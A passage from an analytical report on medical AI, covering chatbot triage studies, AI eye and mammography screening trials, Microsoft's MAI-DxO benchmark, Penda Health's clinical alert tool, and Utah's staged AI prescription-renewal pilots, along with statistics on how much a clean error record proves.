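The participants did much worse than the models they were using. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The researchers read a sample of 30 conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the relevant information. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

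Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Conditions picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users' judgement improved the list very little. This is a serious problem for augmentation, which relies on the person to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

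The participants were paid a small amount to act out a scenario. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

Newer models show encouraging medical knowledge. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, on 29 standardised cases. All 21 reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, though they were poor at listing the possible diagnoses along the way. But the researchers supplied the case details in sequence, so no patient had to work out which symptoms to mention.

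ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, had trouble judging urgency even when it received a carefully written case. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

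ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency and badly on the lowest and highest. It rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52% of the emergencies as not urgent enough. The emergencies it underrated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. It did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Its advice also shifted towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down in a case, with an odds ratio of 11.7, which would raise a 5% chance of a changed recommendation to 38%. People who don't want to go to hospital often play down their symptoms, so this weakness could affect the patients who most need firm advice.

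A patient who goes to a clinic unnecessarily loses an afternoon and takes up an appointment, but a clinician will see the mistake. If a patient with ketoacidosis stays at home, nobody is in a position to notice. A health service that offers such a chatbot should therefore count missed emergencies separately from unnecessary visits.

Taking the chatbot away wouldn't solve the problem, because people would go back to search engines. The control group in the study by Bean and colleagues also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test for these products will be how they perform in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians still have an advantage. Until someone has run that test, describing the task as augmentation identifies who is formally in charge but gives little reason to expect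 the patient to catch an error.

### Screening for eye disease and breast cancer

Screening is the clearest example of automation in diagnosis. Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, and regular eye examinations find the damage while treatment can still save sight. IDx-DR, the retinal software now sold as LumineticsCore, gives the primary-care practice one of two results. The patient either has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or should be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no result.

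*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the software's approval in the United States. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, where the sites' own staff took the photographs after brief training. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. Among the 819 people they could analyse, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (specificity).

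Suppose a practice tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the software finds 87 of them, misses 13, and also refers about 84 people without the disease. Roughly half of the referrals are unnecessary, but an eye specialist examines everyone referred and can correct the mistake. Nobody looks at the photographs of the 13 patients the software missed. The next chance to catch their disease is the test a year later, which is a reasonable wait for a disease that usually progresses slowly but would be far too long for a stroke.

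The main benefit of automation here may be that many patients get examined who otherwise would not. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. One group was offered an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment, and the other received the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% went on to see a specialist.

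Several companies now sell autonomous eye-screening software in the United States, and a billing code for the test has existed since 2021. Despite approval, use grew slowly at first. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, counted about 15,000 claims under that code up to mid-2023, in a country where some 38 million people have diabetes.

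In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

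The first job is automation. The score goes to the system that distributes the work, so this component is ecosystem-level, and no radiologist decides whether each case warrants a second opinion. The second job is provider-facing augmentation, because a radiologist reviews the marks and images before deciding whether to recall the woman. As with the general practice's message software, each job needs its own declaration.

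Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard double reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that screening with AI was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

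In one trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Radiologists also had fewer readings to do, 44% fewer according to an earlier analysis of the same trial.

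The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Screening with AI therefore found about 80 more cancers but prevented only about 11 from appearing between rounds. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity, and it will take later screening rounds to tell them apart.

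Using the software both to allocate readers and to mark images also creates a risk that neither use has alone. If the software gives a low score to an examination that contains a cancer, it removes the second radiologist and is also unlikely to mark the cancer for the first. Interval cancers didn't increase in the trial, which is reassuring, but that result applies to the two uses together. A hospital that used the software for only one of them couldn't assume the same result. The trial also isn't evidence for reading mammograms without any radiologist, because at least one read every examination.

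### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Screening software is used to answer one question about one kind of image. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is designed for the broader task a doctor faces with a new patient, which includes deciding which questions to ask. It coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians, proposing diagnoses, debating them and choosing what to ask or test next.

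Microsoft's researchers evaluated an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* introduced this benchmark. In each case, the AI or physician starts with a short summary and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper", another AI model that has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The benchmark records the final diagnosis and the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

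The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO made the correct diagnosis in 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version set up to limit costs scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

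Those are large differences, but some of the gap on the complex cases comes from who the system was compared with. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such patients, and the comparison included neither. It attributes much of the improvement to the underlying models, of which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best, and says Microsoft's panel arrangement added to it. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore treat a change of model as a change to the component.

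The simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult at the bedside. The gatekeeper answers a question about pain clearly and at once, whereas a real patient may misunderstand it, forget when the pain started or be embarrassed to mention a symptom. Someone has already examined the patient and recorded the result, so the AI never has to feel an abdomen or notice that the patient looks grey. Waiting for a test is safe because the simulated patient can't deteriorate. The journal's cases also end in a definite diagnosis. Many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong, and a system that searches hard for rare diseases could harm them with unnecessary tests.

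Bean and colleagues have direct evidence that simulated patients can be misleading. When they repeated their chatbot experiment with an AI model playing each participant, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. The simulated participants' scores on each scenario were also unrelated to how well real people did on it. Bean and colleagues simulated lay users, while Microsoft's benchmark uses structured cases, but both replace the patient with a model that communicates more reliably than people do.

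Another study came closer to practice by using records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center graded an OpenAI reasoning model at three points, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. The records had the usual gaps and clutter, which made them an improvement on published case reports. But the hospital had already treated the patients, so the model's answers couldn't change what staff did next or what they wrote down.

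These studies also tested a different mode from the one hospitals are likely to adopt first. In the simulation, MAI-DxO was fully automated: it chose the questions, ordered the tests and settled on a diagnosis alone. A hospital would more probably use it to advise a doctor. The score of 83% doesn't predict how often a doctor using MAI-DxO would be right, since she might reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. Bean and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which radiologists and physicians with AI help did worse than the AI by itself.

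Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. This will test whether the system can get the necessary information from real people. If the physicians decide on care without seeing its output, the system will have no authority over that care, and another study will be needed to find out what happens when they do see it.

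### Software that checks decisions during a visit

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult with clinicians while they treated patients. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes for mistakes as they are written, but the clinician makes the final decision. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell signals a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. For a serious problem, a red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

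One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed in an infant with a whooshing heart sound, a possible sign of a congenital defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

Penda and OpenAI studied the tool's introduction in early 2025 (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with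 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI funded the work, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. A bigger problem is that the raters judged written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more complete notes rather than better care.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

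After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Before adjustment, failures were more common with AI, probably because the groups were distributed unevenly among the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial had limited power to detect a small benefit. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, although a large one is unlikely.

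The notes improved again. With AI, the odds that experts would rate the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The trial found no improvement in correct antibiotic use for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the better notes as better decision-making. That may be partly true, but if decisions had generally become much better, some of those other measures should have improved too.

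The clinicians' responses to the alerts may partly explain the result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

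Penda had met the same problem in the earlier study. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who couldn't. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell substantially. The later trial added no such incentives, so the two studies tested somewhat different things. A hospital that copies the software without the coaching would probably get the weaker result.

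One could argue that AI Consult is monitoring rather than augmentation, because it comments only after the clinician has written something, much as a supervisor might. The clinician has to form a view before seeing the software's, which may give some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically.

The alerts are augmentation because the feedback can influence the current decision, and Penda designed the tool so that it would. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, the clinician had often explained the plan by then and found it awkward to go back on it, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit so that the alerts would arrive in time. Njeri's patient got a referral because the feedback came before the child went home.

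The weekly coaching and individual "left in red" rates come after the visits and are meant to change how clinicians handle later ones, so that part of Penda's programme is monitoring. Penda also ran the software in "shadow mode" for the control group, recording the alerts it would have given without displaying them. This is a simple way to find out how often a tool would intervene before giving it any authority. On its own, it is neither augmentation nor monitoring, because clinicians receive no feedback.

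Clinicians can also learn from augmentation. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool raised a red alert on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. But the clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, and the alert rate alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

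Penda added the green tick because clinicians were pausing to see whether an alert was coming, which means they had begun to treat the absence of an alert as information. A green tick on a visit that contains a mistake could stop a clinician from thinking further. The expert panel examined only red alerts, so its review measures how often those alerts were wrong, not how many mistakes the tool missed. A clinic that adopts such a tool should also have someone check a sample of the visits marked green.

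### What accepted automation has in common

People have accepted automation in two of these systems, the eye test and the allocation of mammograms to radiologists. The software has a narrow task in each, either detecting whether a retina shows more than mild disease or estimating how likely a mammogram is to show cancer. Researchers can compare the results with an agreed standard and count the errors. A diagnostic chatbot has no fixed list of possible answers, so its error rate is much harder to measure.

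The eye and mammogram software also work from images that staff take in a set way, so results from one clinic are a fair guide to results at another. The eye software can reject a picture that is too blurred. Patients' messages vary widely, and if a patient leaves out a symptom, the omission cannot be detected from the message.

Finally, a positive result has a defined next step. The patient goes to an eye specialist, or the mammogram goes to a second radiologist, so a person can correct a false alarm. This safeguard works only if the next step happens. In the trial with young people, about a third of those with an abnormal eye test never saw a specialist, so even a correct result made no difference to them.

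A defined next step after a negative result is just as important. The eye patient returns in a year, and one radiologist still reads the low-risk mammogram. But if a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home, they have no follow-up appointment where anyone would notice the mistake. A health service could reduce that risk by separating out a narrow task, such as asking every user the same few questions about signs of stroke and connecting anyone who answers yes to the emergency line. It could also have a nurse call the next day when the advice was to wait. The rest of the conversation would remain augmentation, and patients would still have difficulty judging the advice.

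## Prescribing and renewing medicines

A prescription leads straight to a drug, whereas a positive screening result leads to another examination. The patient may take the first tablet the same evening, so it matters a great deal whether a doctor considers the case before the prescription goes out or a week later. Utah is running pilots that move prescribing from augmentation to automation in written stages, each with a set number of patients. At first, physicians approve each prescription that the AI prepares. If the results are good, the AI then issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them later.

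Doctronic, the company in the first pilot, runs a medical chatbot and offers video visits with doctors. In the pilot, which started in January 2026, Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Utah waived its rules to allow this, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

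### How Doctronic handles a request

The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025.

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. This stops people from collecting extra refills under several names.
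2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and checks that the name matches.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription and dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician.
4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has new side effects, allergies, illnesses or other medicines. It also asks about any blood tests that should have taken place.
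5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients pay $4 per renewal and can have a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear their request.

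Some of these steps are automated at every stage of the pilot. If the software can't match the patient's name or read the label, it turns the person away with an email address for technical support, and no clinician learns that someone may be about to run out of a medicine. The software also conducts the interview, so a physician who approves the renewal works from the answers it collected and can't easily tell what else it should have asked.

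The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control pills and vitamin E. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Warfarin, lithium and methotrexate are absent because they require regular blood tests.

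The company's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Renewing a prescription is a different task, because urgent care usually means deciding what to do about a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since someone chose the drug.

### The stages

Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and there is a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. The first stage is augmentation if the physician really considers each case. The other two are automation with retrospective review.

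News and legal commentary describe the stages differently from the signed agreement. Medical Economics and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both report that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, not the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage in which the company checks a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires a review of every case. These accounts may reflect later changes, since the state can amend the plan in writing, or the company's own intentions. Without a published amendment, the agreement is the better guide.

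The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 renewals in each class would mean 2,250 prior approvals. If the 250 patients are instead spread over all 192 drugs, they average just over one patient per drug, and some drugs may not appear in the first stage.

The agreement also names the measures that the company must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's Medical Licensing Board, says that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, but leaves officials to judge what counts as consistent safety.

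### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

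Per 1,000 requests, that comes to 720 recommended renewals and 280 escalations. Physicians questioned roughly 65 of the recommendations and considered roughly 87 of the escalations unnecessary. An unnecessary escalation takes some of the patient's time, but a physician then deals with the request.

A second physician looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore overruled about two-thirds of the first physician's concerns. If the second physician was right, prior review of 1,000 recommended renewals would delay 60 sound ones to catch 30 doubtful ones. Leaving aside the physicians' time, this review would still be worthwhile if a doubtful renewal does more than twice as much harm as a delay. That seems likely for an anticoagulant but not for an antihistamine.

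The 97% agreement rate is also biased in the AI's favor. Only disagreements were reviewed a second time, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved.

All the reviewers were Doctronic physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the results show whether the AI drew a reasonable conclusion from its interview, but not whether it interviewed the patient well. To test the interview, an independent clinician would have to interview some of the same patients, or read their full medical records, without seeing the AI's summary. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

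Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. If the company counts patients the way the agreement does, the first stage ends at 250 patients, so the results cover at most about that many people, some with more than one request. If there were 250 requests, physicians would have reviewed 180 recommended renewals. Allowing for chance, the observed 91% agreement rate would then be compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 94%.

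Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first stage, so no patient should have received a renewal by then without a physician's prior approval. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension it allows.

About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, though the state thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit belong to the later stages. The results so far show that the AI mostly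 agrees with the company's doctors, but they do not show that patients take their medicine more reliably.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after the system was running (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

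The American College of Physicians said that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a patient is getting worse. It opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also rejected the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task.

State officials replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. They pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to escalate complex or conflicting cases, and that patients still had to see a clinician regularly. They invited the Board to examine the data with them, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

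The reply is convincing about the first stage but doesn't answer the objection to the later ones. The Board was worried about renewals that no doctor considers, and the first stage has none. For the second and third stages, the state answers that the company will have to prove itself first, and how convincing that is depends on how much the first stage's results can prove.

The two sides also compare the AI with different things. The Board describes a renewal as a careful doctor would do it. The state, in its memorandum two weeks later, says that a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Both descriptions are probably accurate. A trial could settle which matters more by assigning patients at random to Doctronic or their usual route, then counting missed doses, harmful renewals and hospital visits. The agreement provides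 for reviews of the AI's decisions but not for such a comparison.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the state considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's electronic health record. A dispensing record shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, in what dose and when. It doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, a reaction after a single dose, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It can also miss a new diagnosis that the patient doesn't mention, such as kidney disease, or bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant.

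Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation asks Doctronic to renew apixaban, an anticoagulant. The record shows that he has collected it every month for two years, but not that his kidneys have been getting weaker, which can leave more of the drug in his blood and make bleeding more likely. He may not know about the change in his kidneys, so he could answer every question honestly without revealing it.

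Emergency doctors also often lack the full record, but they can examine the patient and usually prescribe a short course. Long-term treatment depends on slow changes in blood pressure, kidney function or mood between renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore accepts that missing information generally matters most in chronic care, which Doctronic's pilot is meant to provide.

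The Office nevertheless decided against making the health record compulsory. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and many telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they have never met. Requiring the health record would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. Under the softer rule the Office recommended, Doctronic must suggest retrieving the record or booking a free telehealth appointment by the patient's second visit to the platform. Patients may decline both, and the company then records the reason.

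The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks, because an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the patient can reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic replaces the prescriber for the renewal. But the argument about access is serious. A person who can't get an appointment may stop taking an anticoagulant, and the resulting risk of a stroke has to be weighed against the risk of a poorly informed renewal.

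The memorandum also proposes conditions for several drugs that worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | Remove it from the list, and other drugs of its kind |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate after any yes; limit the first supply to 30 days; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
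| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short tapering course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

These conditions are sensible, but they undercut the argument for the softer rule. The Office justified that rule partly by saying that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. It then asked for current laboratory results before anyone could renew an anticoagulant. In effect, the health record is optional for most drugs and partly compulsory for a few, which is a better policy than applying either rule to the whole list. The same reasoning may extend to metformin and statins, which are also on the list, because the memorandum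 names them as drugs for which kidney or liver tests are relevant.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that one drug was removed from the list and that the pilot now has clearer procedures for some others and better requirements for health records and continuity of care.

### Other pilots

Utah has approved other companies for different tasks and at different stages. Legion Health renews some psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health, whose pilot began in September 2026, goes further than Legion and Doctronic by issuing first prescriptions, but only to adults and only for acne treatments applied to the skin.

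| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew medicines, mostly for long-term conditions | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Prescribe and refill acne treatments |
| Physician approves each one first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

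Nolla's AI makes a harder decision than a renewal, which relies on a diagnosis a clinician has already made. It has to judge from photographs of the face and answers to structured questions whether the person has acne and how bad it is. It can only choose among treatment plans approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It doesn't offer tablets or treat severe acne.

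Nolla's first stage is nevertheless less than half as long as Doctronic's. This is defensible because most of Nolla's mistakes would be easy to undo. If a cream irritates someone's skin, they can stop using it, but a person who has bled into the brain after an unsuitable anticoagulant renewal may never recover. The main exception is a mistaken diagnosis that delays treatment for something more serious than acne. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but agreement on common cases is weak evidence of how it handles such rare cases.

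Legion's pilot has a written pass mark, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physician agreement with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement would be far below the first mark, and its 97% after a second opinion would also miss it. The two pilots may define agreement differently, since most of the disagreements at Doctronic were requests for more information. Still, it is odd that two pilots in the same state have such similar stages but such different tests for moving to the next one.

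A pass mark has to allow for luck. To pass the first stage, Legion can have at most 4 disagreements with physicians in its first 250 requests. A system that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing, and one at exactly 98% has about a 44% chance. The stricter second mark makes a weak system much less likely to get all the way through, but by the time that mark applies, the system's prescriptions are going out before anyone has checked them.

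### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that physicians find no serious errors in the first stage. How often might the AI still make one? Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in each case, and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of no serious errors in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

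(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 74% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 47% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 22% |
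| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But a system that makes a serious error for 3 patients in every 1,000 has nearly an even chance of getting through 250 patients without one. If the true rate were 1.2%, physicians would expect to find about 12 serious errors among the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second stage, after the prescriptions had reached the pharmacy. The second stage therefore has to be safe even if the AI is somewhat worse than the first stage suggested. Reviewing each case the same day would help, because many patients would not yet have taken much of the drug.

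The conflicting accounts of the second stage matter because the same calculation gives a different upper bound on the serious error rate for each. If physicians review all 1,000 patients and find no serious errors, the bound is 0.3%. If they review a 10% sample of 100 patients and find none, the bound is 3%, which is weaker than the bound from the first stage.

The bounds in the table are too low if reviewers miss errors. If they notice only 60% of serious errors, for example, the bound after 250 cases with no errors found rises from 1.2% to 2%. At Doctronic, reviewers are most likely to miss errors caused by information the AI never collected, and reviewing more cases in the same way would not uncover them.

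The mix of drugs also matters. If 10 of the first 250 patients take an anticoagulant, finding no errors in those 10 renewals is compatible with an error rate as high as 26% for anticoagulants. (This figure comes from the full equation because the shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases.) The other 240 patients add little, because renewing an allergy tablet successfully is weak evidence about anticoagulants. Counting 250 renewals in each drug class, as some reports describe, would be clearly better. Better still, the state could let the AI renew allergy tablets on its own but require prior approval for anticoagulants until the AI has a long enough record with them.

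Cases may not be independent. A patient who renews three medicines in one evening gives the same answers each time, so the three renewals are closer to one case than to three. If the software misreads a certain kind of label, it will probably misread it every time. A tired doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, but a software error like this can affect hundreds within weeks.

Finally, the AI's record applies only to the version that produced it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged many escalations too cautious. Doctronic also hopes to add some of the diabetes drugs that it left out at first. Either change would give the AI cases that it has so far passed to physicians, and these are likely to be harder than the ones it has been renewing. They should have their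 own period of prior approval. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the current drugs low-risk but warns about "scope creep", according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In her experience, agreeing to one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger one.

### Automated insulin delivery

Many people with type 1 diabetes already let software decide their doses. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm works out how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. Nobody could approve close to 300 adjustments a day, so the clinician chooses settings for each patient, such as the usual background rate, the amount of insulin for a given amount of carbohydrate and the most the pump may deliver. In most systems, the person still tells the pump about meals. If the sensor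 fails, the pump goes back to its preset rate.

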